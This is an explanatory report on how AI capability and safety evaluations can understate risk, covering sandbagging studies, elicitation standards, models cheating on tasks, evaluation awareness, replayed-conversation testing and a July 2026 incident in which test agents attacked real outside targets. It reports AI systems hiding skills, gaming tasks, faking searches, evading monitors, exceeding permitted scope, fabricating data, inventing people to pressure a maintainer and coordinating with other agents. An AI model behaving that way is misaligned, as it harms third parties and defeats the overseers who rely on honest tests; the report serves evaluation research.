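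The results with weak examples support Clymer's worry about the second premise. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude.

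One of their reinforcement learning methods was to have the model write 640 answers, train it on the best 64, and repeat this 50 times. This recovered most of the lost performance on programming and on criticizing code. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

These models were small, and a password is a much simpler rule than whatever might cause a real model to hold back. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. So how a skill was hidden made a difference in that case, though not an enormous one.

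*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a later paper, used larger models and an opposing team that tried to hide the skill. Two of the five models in the final round, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The investigators couldn't reliably restore the models' performance by prompting. Training on one correct example of the task always restored it, but the researchers established this for Oak only after the exercise, because the investigators had run out of time to set up training for the hacking puzzles.

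Training on a different task was less reliable. Training Cedar on one example from a set of science questions raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on an example from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by seven points but did not improve its hacking. The gap in Clymer's first premise is that a model sandbagging on one narrow subject can keep doing so after training on everything else.

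The training also raised scores beyond what unlocking the models would. Training on one example raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. A harmless model gained ten points on the science questions. At noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), most of the models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the example. These gains made it hard for the investigators to tell which models had been sandbagging, and they classified only two of the five correctly. Somebody who only wants a ceiling doesn't need to know which models were sandbagging, because they can train every model on the task and use the higher score.

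Researchers have since made the checks harder to pass. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* uses a version of the locked model in which both the answers and the internal activity change when the password is missing. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that successfully resisted attempts to restore their skills through reinforcement learning.

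A method can pass such checks and still fail on the problem that matters. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines methods that draw out what a model knows without correct answers to train on. It warns that testing these methods on standard benchmarks would probably give overoptimistic results, and that a weakness may stay hidden until the method fails catastrophically. Clymer adds that researchers can hide only skills they already know how to bring out, so no such check can cover a skill that no one has elicited.

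### How much elicitation is enough

A tester could always try one more prompt, so standards for elicitation have to specify when a reasonable tester may stop. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and has drawn up a checklist for its own teams. The scientific part covers setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study, choosing a type of analysis, and checking that the test answers haven't leaked into the training data. Teams report their failures as well as their successes, so that others don't repeat the failures. The craft part covers fixing glaring faults, using tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats some of this advice as evolving norms.

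The institute also adjusts elicitation to the attacker. Attackers differ in how well they can write prompts and judge the answers, and in how much computation they can pay for, so the institute uses elicitation experiments to put a model's abilities in context for different kinds of attacker. Human-bounding elicitation can therefore stop once the testers have clearly outdone the attackers they are worried about.

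Testers can also take elicitation too far. If they credit a model with every conceivable improvement, almost any model will look dangerous. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could pose risks by acting autonomously, and tried to avoid making it overly conservative. METR suggests that its elicitation guidelines could be useful for any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

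The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the nearest thing to an official standard. Signing is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing against them in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must match the abilities of likely misusers and use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, suit the model's expected use and minimize deception by the model during the evaluation. The code's examples of such methods include adjusting computation, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

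In Clymer's terms, the requirement to match misusers is meant to bound what humans could do, and the requirement on deception is meant to bound what deployment might unlock. A developer can meet the first by hiring good enough people, but it's much less clear how anyone would show they had met the second.

Outsiders can help judge whether a developer has done enough if they have suitable access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that signatories must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators and let them use the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. A signatory is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

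To defend a decision to stop elicitation, a tester could show that scores have leveled off as the budget grows, that the same methods recover hidden skills from locked models, and that the result is far enough below the danger threshold to allow for imperfect elicitation. The margin matters most because the other two are evidence only about methods the tester has already tried.

### Why a ceiling expires

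A ceiling on what attackers can do becomes outdated as elicitation methods improve. A permanent ceiling for a freely available model would require a team that could stand in for the entire community of machine-learning researchers, and Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble one.

He suggests forecasting the improvements and monitoring them. To monitor them, the developer treats the deployment as a series of short periods in which nothing important changes, and repeats the evaluation as scaffolding and training methods advance. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers, so it can keep pace with them.

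Suppose a model scores 12% on a hacking test, its developer considers 30% dangerous, and better elicitation methods add about five points every three months. The model would reach 30% in around 11 months. A developer who hosts the model could retest it every three months and tighten the safeguards, or withdraw it, well before then. Each result would have to hold as a ceiling only until the next test. This works only while the weights stay secure and the improvements come gradually. If a new technique added 20 points overnight, users would have access to a dangerous model until the next test.

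A developer who has released the weights can run the same tests, but can't recall the copies when the score reaches 30%. So the evaluation before release has to allow for every improvement people will make for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A margin of 18 points might be ample for a hosted model but far too small for a released one.

Evaluators can at least state which models a result is meant to cover. When METR assessed GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models replicating without permission. It later judged that a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was such an increment, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting. METR could therefore apply its earlier conclusion to the new model.

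### When the model cheats

Even with good elicitation, the tester has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, and had the right to approve the post. METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this doesn't measure how long the model can run.

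METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

To see why this matters, imagine a model that attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. The table shows its success rate under each rule, beside the time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that R&D World reports from METR's evaluation:

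| How the tester treats cheating | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours |

The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, far outside the range METR can measure reliably with its tasks. The middle figure has a wide confidence interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed the data from several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

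The usual rule counts a model's cheating attempts as failures. This can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly, so the result is a floor rather than a ceiling. Counting the attempts as successes gives an upper bound for those tasks under those conditions, because honest attempts couldn't have scored any higher. Discarding them gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which seems unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The evaluation therefore gave a floor of about 11 hours and no usable ceiling.

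The choice of rule also gives people some room to get the answer they want. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to define and agree on danger thresholds when they design a test, not after the results are in. The same advice makes sense for rules about cheating, and METR did have a standard rule. But no rule can show what the model would have done without cheating. To find that out, testers have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

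## How test conditions differ from deployment conditions

Even after thorough elicitation, dominance can fail. Test conditions can differ from the conditions of use along seven dimensions, and on each of them a change that looks harsher may not produce more failures:

| Dimension | A change that looks harsher | Why failures may not increase |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Expert-level questions | A model can fail them and still help a beginner with basic steps |
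| Model version | The most capable model | Older models may overstep their instructions more often |
| Safeguards | Switching them off | The model may behave much the same without them |
| Tools and internet access | More tools, all working | Some failures happen only when a tool is missing or broken |
| Prompts | Openly hostile requests | Some failures happen only on ordinary requests |
| Length of run | More time to think and act | The model has more chances to notice that the setting is artificial |
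| Awareness of the test | A more extreme temptation | The model may recognize the test and behave well |

A test can also be harsher than deployment in one respect and milder in another. Whether it is harsher overall then depends on which respect matters more for the failure being tested, and the tester may have no way of knowing that.

### When a proxy task stands in for the real one

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so testers ask it laboratory troubleshooting questions instead. Barnett and Thiergart treat a low score on such a proxy as reassuring only if anyone who could do the dangerous task could also answer the questions.

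A high score on a proxy test signals danger only if the ability it measures is close to sufficient for the dangerous task, and few proxies meet that condition. For example, a pilot has to read the instruments to land in fog, so someone who can't read them can't land, but many people who can read them would still crash. A low score also stops being reassuring if the fog lifts, because the pilot can then look out of the window. Barnett and Thiergart worry about unanticipated routes like this.

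As with elicitation, they think testers might be able to justify relying on a proxy when the risk is misuse by people, but not when the risk is a model acting on its own, because the model might succeed without the tested skill, in ways no human would.

Developers also test for *precursors*, abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden backdoor. But if two abilities depend on the same underlying skill, they may appear together, in which case the precursor would give no warning. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers currently have no rigorous way to rule this out.

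### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Models now do very well on the biology proxies. Every model compared in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) outscored the human experts on a written test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens.

Language models can also make beginners much better at biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours to solve such problems. Those who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the beginners weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

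*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

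The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got the DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

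Only nine people finished, so the trial was too small to tell a substantial effect from none, and it doesn't show that the models were useless. Its 95% interval runs from a 76% reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

Other results favored the participants with models. Of these, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

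The trial was harsher than ordinary use because the models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. It was milder in other ways, because a determined group might include someone with laboratory experience, take longer than eight weeks, and use newer models. The 5.2% success rate is therefore not a ceiling on how often people with access to a model would succeed.

The cell-growing result also suggests how an expert-level benchmark can understate a model's danger. A model that failed every expert question might still give a beginner correct instructions for keeping cells alive. If many would-be attackers get stuck at that step, the model could be dangerous despite its low score.

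### Model version

Outside testers often receive a version of the model that differs slightly from the one the public will use. Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. When the snapshot became unavailable, they ran one comparison on the released model instead, which they considered acceptable because the two had given very similar results on related measures. Someone still has to check that a near-final version is close to the release, although it usually will be.

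The released product can also change. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often ChatGPT models misbehaved in various ways. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's lifetime than between that model and the next. They note that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate the comparison. A test before release can't cover adjustments the developer makes later.

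When a company offers several models, testing the most capable one gives a reasonable ceiling on the capabilities of the others, since a weaker model is unlikely to manage an attack that a stronger one can't. But a weaker model can still have a greater propensity to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where a model might make an unauthorized payment or leak data. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released by September 2026, caused such outcomes in 3.4% of cases. Three older GPT-5.6 models caused them in between 13.5% and 19.7% of cases, so testing Astra alone would have badly understated the risk from the others.

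### Results with and without safeguards

Testers remove a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, and leave them on to test the safeguards themselves. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish the results of both kinds of test.

Suppose people can use two models only through the developer's servers. The first can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, but its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, whatever the task. The second has no safeguards but can complete only 0.4% of the tasks. Both score 0.4% when tested as released. If somebody steals the weights and removes any safeguards, the first model's score rises to 40%, while the second's stays at 0.4%.

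Bowen and colleagues set out what a developer should conclude from each combination of results:

| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find no dangerous capability | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Testers find a dangerous capability | Restricted access through the developer's servers may be safe, if the weights are secure | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

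Attackers keep inventing *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's refusals, so Bowen and colleagues treat a test of a model with safeguards as only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause. Testing the model without safeguards comes closer to a worst case, but they accept that it may still miss some of what the model can do.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that companies rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, while Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused. Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. Because publishing full details might help attackers, Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies give those details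 to approved government bodies and publish at least whether a model crossed each danger threshold.

Removing a safeguard doesn't always make a test much harsher. In the simulated workplaces, OpenAI ran its models with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to get the user's approval before acting. Without the policy, the rate of unintended outcomes rose from 8.0% to 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.0% to 3.4% for Astra. Astra also leaked data slightly less often without the policy (4.3%) than with it (4.5%). Astra's differences are small enough that they may well be chance, but they suggest that the policy prevented few of its failures.

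### Tools and internet access

Testers usually make a test harsher by adding tools, but removing a tool can make an honesty test harsher because it creates a problem the model could conceal. OpenAI gave models a task that required a web search when the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often they failed to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

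Tools sometimes fail in deployment. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, so a test in which every tool works may be milder than ordinary deployment.

Testers can't safely connect an unreleased model to real systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict. One solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the simulating model a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real session and one simulated session and asked which was real. When the simulating model had none of these resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time.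 When it had all of them, the figure was 49.5%, about what the judge would get by guessing.

### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Small changes in a model's instructions can greatly change its behavior. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who writes careful instructions may therefore see much less misbehavior than a user who writes hurried ones.

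Benchmark prompts are also unlike what most people type. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity score of about 0.18 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. Two methods of measuring similarity gave almost the same result.

If a test's prompts differ in mix from users' requests, finding no failures does not by itself put a limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose a model fails on every request that rhymes and on nothing else, and the test samples from prompts of which one in a million rhymes. A test with 520 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, but the model will fail 90% of the time in an app for poets where 90% of requests rhyme.

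To get from the test to use, the tester needs what Kaur calls a linking assumption. Dominance is one. Another is that no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test. Write q(c) for the share of the test that falls in context c, and w(c) and r(c), as before, for the share of use and the failure rate there. Then w(c) is at most k × q(c) in every context, so

failure rate in use = Σ w(c) r(c) ≤ k × Σ q(c) r(c) = k × failure rate in the test

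If k is 10, AdvBench's upper bound of 0.57% after a run with no failures would become 5.7%. In the poetry app, k is 900,000, so the bound is useless. A tester can estimate k from past traffic for common kinds of request, but not for a kind that nobody has noticed.

Kaur notes that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the measured distance doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attackers' prompts. A benchmark of hostile prompts may represent attackers well even if it represents other users badly, but there is apparently no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

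Hard prompts can also mislead a developer about whether a new model is an improvement. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether these prompts predicted changes in how often each kind of forbidden content, such as sexual content, appeared in ordinary use. When the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the prompts predicted the direction correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

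Prompts that defeat one model may not defeat another. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says two older models' low scores on a set of jailbreaks were to be expected, because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI tried to make the comparison fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to train Astra.

Some failures occur without a hostile prompt. For example, GPT-5.1 developed a habit that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which it uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

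### Length of run

Allowing an attacker more attempts makes a test harsher. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, hid malicious instructions in material that the models read while working. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A longer conversation can also reveal failures that a short one does not. In some of the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude models declined a task at first but did it after two or three automated reminders to continue, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed the later compliance.

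But a longer run gives the model more chances to work out that it is in a test. Astra sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the institute's simulations, and each additional simulated reply could contain another. Longer reasoning may have the same effect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Part of the increase may be only because a model has more room to mention its suspicions when it writes more reasoning.

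### Tests that the model recognizes

A short formula shows how recognition can make an extreme scenario milder than ordinary use. Write a for the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, g for its failure rate in those runs, and f for its failure rate in the others. The tester observes

failure rate in the test = (1 − a) × f + a × g

Suppose testers offer a model an enormous bribe to leak a secret. The model would accept 10% of the time if it believed the offer was real, but it recognizes the test in 97% of runs and always refuses in those runs. The testers observe a failure rate of 0.03 × 10% = 0.3%. Now suppose an ordinary user asks for the same secret with a flimsy excuse. The model gives in only 1% of the time when it believes the request is real, but it suspects a test in just 5% of conversations, so it fails in about 0.95% of them. The bribe's failure rate is about a third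 of the excuse's, even though the bribe works ten times as often when the model believes the request is real.

Tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It usually recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

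These figures show that a model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it thinks about this while working. To check for this, the team searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. One study it cites found that this awareness had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. In another, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, and in a third, such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

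Models may change their behavior during a test without mentioning that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training can make them act more safely, even when their reasoning shows no sign of this knowledge. A tester who discards every run in which the model mentions a test may therefore still keep runs in which the model recognized the test without saying so.

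A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in a test. OpenAI warns that a model may be careless because it wrongly thinks nothing around it is real. In the simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the AI Security Institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes that the targets are fake, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then exceeded their permitted scope.

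### Building tests that look like deployment

Souly and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tried to build tests that a model couldn't tell from real use. They started with Petri, a program in which one language model simulates the user and the tools for the model being tested. The simulated tools were often suspiciously convenient, so the team inspected the traffic between Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic's servers. They then copied Claude Code's tools and the way it makes requests.

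To check the result, the researchers took records of their colleagues' real Claude Code sessions and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time.

Models could still tell that the scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests, often because the situation was so sensitive and the stakes so high. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which they had mostly removed. They argue that suspicion caused by the task does little harm if the task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

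That seems right for a rare task that would look like a test wherever it came up. It is less reassuring if companies start giving models such work every day, because the models might then stop suspecting a test. Results from models that did suspect one would then be a poor guide to how models behave in that work.

Petri can also rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model says it is in a test. This produces more convincing conversations, but a tester who looks only at the last attempt will understate how often the model suspected a test. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for all attempts and for the last one alone.

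### Replaying real conversations

Another approach starts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. They had an unreleased model write the next reply, then used a grader to count how often it misbehaved. This estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, not a ceiling, because the conversations are a sample of normal traffic.

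The method was applied to recent GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On forbidden content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. GPT-5.2 could also barely tell the replayed conversations from real ones.

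Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing the method with a forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The replays were more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior but no better overall. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favored the no-change forecast. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted eight more accurately.

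Their least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real product rather than from changes in what people asked. They calculate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

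Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This increase is surprisingly small given that the conversations were over a year old when the GPT-5 models came out. The method might do worse for another company's models.

The replays in the ChatGPT study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The model wrote only one reply per conversation, so users couldn't react to it. Replays also can't show what people will ask once a new model can do new things, and they are a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for it afterwards,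 as vehicle testers do, but they haven't tried this yet.

### Zero failures in the tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same method before releasing Astra. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 flags on the same tasks. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such flags for Astra is about one in 18,000 tasks like these.

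Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the gap may be due more to Astra than to the replays. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

OpenAI also set a trap by taking the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hiding a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Sol's result serves as a positive control, showing that the trap can elicit attacks. Astra's written reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the problems were impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the trap, so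 there is little sign that Astra did better only because it recognized the trap.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, presented Astra as better aligned than Sol without mentioning evaluation awareness. Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to state that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In the revised card, OpenAI advises readers to weigh such results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. According to the card, the trap provides limited evidence about other tasks because it involved only two planted systems and unusually difficult problems.

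Astra's results in other tests bear this out:

| Test | How often Astra failed |
|---|---|
| Attacking the forbidden system in the trap | 0% |
| Trying to get around a monitor that had blocked a command | 0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning or an access restriction | 19% |
| Malicious actions in simulated hacking challenges, internet not mentioned | 12% |
| The same challenges, internet access explicitly ruled out | 0.4% |
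| Serious misbehavior in replayed coding tasks | 0.063% |

The rates measure different things, and OpenAI describes most of the situations with warnings as low-stakes. But a reader who had seen only the top two rows might have expected the other rates to be zero.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because the model often recognized that it was being tested and the testers had little time.

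## What a failure under worst-case conditions shows

Suppose an AI agent attacks a stranger's computer in eight of 100 very harsh test runs. People might draw any of four conclusions from this, and each needs different support:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model can behave this way | One genuine attack that the set-up did not dictate |
| It will do so in at most about 14% of real sessions | Dominance, and enough independent runs |
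| It will do so in about 8% of real sessions | Test conditions that match use, or a way to convert the result |
| It does so more often than another model | The same test for both, and a gap too large to be chance |

Showing that the behavior is possible requires the least evidence. The testers don't need dominance, a large sample or realistic conditions, but they do need to rule out a false alarm by the grader and check that nobody told the model to attack. They should also state exactly what the test showed to be possible. For example, the light-emitting diodes did fail in a new way under extreme heat and current, but no customer would run them under those conditions.

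A ceiling needs dominance, as it does after a pass, and after a failure it is often too high to be of use.

Estimating the failure rate in real use is harder still, because usually nobody knows how often real sessions resemble the test. If such sessions make up a share w of real use and fail at a rate r, the overall failure rate is at least w × r, since failures in other sessions can only add to it. For example, if one real session in 50,000 resembles the test, an 8% failure rate in those sessions contributes 1.6 failures per million sessions overall.

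### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. They wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models.

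On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Some agents had been acting against real people and organizations without being asked. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

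AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This is very good evidence that the behavior is possible. The internet and the maintainer were both real, so an unconvincing simulation can't explain the result.

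The rates are much less certain. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs weren't independent. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. An early failure therefore made later ones more likely. If, hypothetically, six of the nine runs went wrong only because of what earlier agents had left, the rate without that help would have been 3 in 43, or 7%.

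AISI's own mistakes contributed too. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. The testers also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

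The result gives a ceiling for Mythos 5 in public use only if this kind of failure is at least as likely in the test as in public use. That is plausible, since the public gets the model with its classifiers on and mostly gives it other work. It isn't certain, because a member of the public might run an agent for longer or give it access to more accounts. If the 43 runs had been independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 34%, or one session in three, which is far above any sensible tolerance for attacks on strangers.

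The figures are of very little use as an estimate for the public. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But many other evaluators also ran models with the internet on and the classifiers off, so the test conditions were close to their own. They could reasonably have taken 10 in 122 as a rough guide to how often such a run would go wrong. AISI has since decided to monitor its evaluations as they run and to restrict internet access more finely.

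A much larger search suggests that the behavior is concentrated in such settings. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about, which served as a positive control, and no others as severe. All four had occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The search didn't cover AISI's incident.

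In the table, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to misbehave, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With the invented figure of 3 in 43 for Mythos 5, the gap could easily arise by chance. The other five models had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves 21% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without misbehaving. The incident therefore gives some reason to think Mythos 5 is more prone to this behavior than Sol, but hardly any reason to think the other five models are safe.

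### Simulating the incident with GPT-6 Astra

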